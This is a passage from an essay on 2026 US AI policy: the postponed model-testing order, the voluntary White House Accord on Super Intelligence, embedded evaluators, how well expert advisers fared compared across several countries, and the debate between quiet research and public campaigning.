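The federal government nearly adopted its own testing regime that spring. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that seemed able to find security holes in software around the world. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms, according to Fortune (2026). By May Trump had an executive order on model testing ready to sign, but he postponed the signing indefinitely while technology executives were travelling to the ceremony. David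 Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played a key role in lobbying him against the order, according to another Fortune (2026) report.

Trump signed a different order on 2 June. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the companies, rather than the government, were shaping the debate on AI and cybersecurity.

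On 12 September, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. He committed Anthropic to the idea unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could presumably watch a model during training, while an ordinary auditor may see only what the company hands over afterwards.

Seventeen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met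 Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and almost like a constitution, but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor or a narrow test and still say it had kept its promise. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

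It isn't publicly established who drafted the accord or which experts advised on it. The companies probably helped, since the text speaks for them in the first person ("each of our companies") and its promise of outside evaluation resembles Amodei's. But the resemblance doesn't show who wrote what. If the idea did come from Amodei, the accord weakened it. The four promises don't say that evaluators will work inside the companies, and they leave out his call for the industry to coordinate the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

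Trump does have official science advisers. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) criticizes his advisory council, co-chaired by Sacks, for having only one scientist among its first 13 appointees. The council's membership doesn't show whether Trump consulted it about the accord.

### Were named advisers more effective?

| Result | Where the proposal came from | Who announced it | Who got the credit | What it led to |
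|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI institute | Clifford helped design the taskforce | Sunak | Mainly Sunak | A lasting, funded body with voluntary access to models |
| Biden's AI order | White House staff, with drafts from RAND | Biden | Biden | Binding reporting rules, repealed in January 2025 |
| SB 53 | Wiener, drawing partly on the expert group | Newsom | Newsom, Wiener and the experts | A law with penalties, but no compulsory audits |
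| White House Accord | Not established | Trump | Trump and the executives | Voluntary promises |

The proposals from named advisers have lasted better, but four cases can't show that naming the advisers was the reason. A new president can repeal an executive order whoever drafted it, and Trump had promised to repeal this one. If the White House used RAND's drafts, as Politico reported, those drafts also helped produce binding duties, whereas Clifford's summit produced none. The table can include an unnamed adviser only if a reporter has found out about the advice.

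The cases differ more clearly in accountability. MPs questioned Clifford six days after the summit. The Californian experts published a draft that anyone could criticise before it influenced a law. Cruz, a senator in the minority party who was looking for evidence against the administration, sent RAND his letter nearly eleven months after Biden signed the order. The records on Buchanan's secondment became public about five years after it began.

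An official title doesn't guarantee much accountability either. Clifford's appointment ended two days after he gave evidence, so MPs could question him in that role only once. He declined to discuss what individual countries had said in the negotiations. The people who had advised Sunak's office informally didn't appear.

RAND's low profile also made it easier for opponents to define its role. In his letter, Cruz linked RAND's drafting to a supposed plan to censor Americans' speech and called the government's safety standards "woke". If RAND had published a proposal, he might have attacked it just as fiercely, but readers could have checked his description against the text. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that RAND's role in the order came up again when members of Congress questioned a federal research grant to it.

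An unnamed adviser can still be accountable to the leader and to the officials who check the advice. That may be enough for ordinary technical help with a bill, but less so when the adviser's funder has a known position on it. Publishing each fellow's funder and subjects of work would address much of this problem.

### The case for public campaigning

Some campaigners think people worried about AI rely far too much on research and quiet advice. By one campaigner's estimate in 2025, about 200 people in the United States worked full-time on AI governance research, while about 56 worked as advocates, taking proposals to politicians and the public. After allowing for researchers who also do some advocacy, the estimated ratio was still nearly three to one. These campaigners say most of this research never reaches anyone who could act on it. They suggest that researchers ask themselves which officials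 they have spoken to this month, and whether any changed their mind or promised to act.

Their main argument is that research helps only through the people who use it. If each of the 56 advocates wins ten small changes a year, one more advocate would add ten. To add as many, a researcher would have to make all 56 advocates about 1.8% more successful. The first few researchers in a new field can probably do that, but the two hundredth seems less likely to.

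Researchers and advocates overlap more than this suggests. Alstott was a researcher by title, but he took a proposal to about 40 congressional staff and testified to the Senate. The estimate also leaves out government employees, who may use research without any advocate bringing it to them. It came from a campaigner whose organisation was short of money, though that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

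The critics also dislike the low profile that many AI safety groups keep. Politicians have no particular reason to call a group in an AI emergency if they think it is an ordinary national security think tank, and they have reason to distrust it if they find out that it isn't. The groups reply that they want to avoid attacks from people like Cruz. RAND's experience shows that this fear is reasonable, but also that a low profile may only delay the attack.

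California gives some support to both sides, because quiet expert advice and public campaigning may each have needed the other there. SB 1047 had a loud public campaign behind it, and Newsom vetoed it. In Levy's model, such pressure can even make refusal attractive to a leader who wants to seem independent. But the campaign probably also made it hard for Newsom to do nothing, which is why he needed a group of experts. When their report came out, Wiener had a bill ready and campaign groups were supporting it again.

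Campaigning matters most when a proposal threatens the interests of powerful people. Few experts can match Zuckerberg's private access to a president, and in May 2026 that kind of access got the testing order postponed at the last moment. In its account of the episode, Fortune also reported that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI. An expert with a good memo can't do much with that fact, but a campaign might use it to persuade a president that he would get more credit for signing the order than for postponing it.
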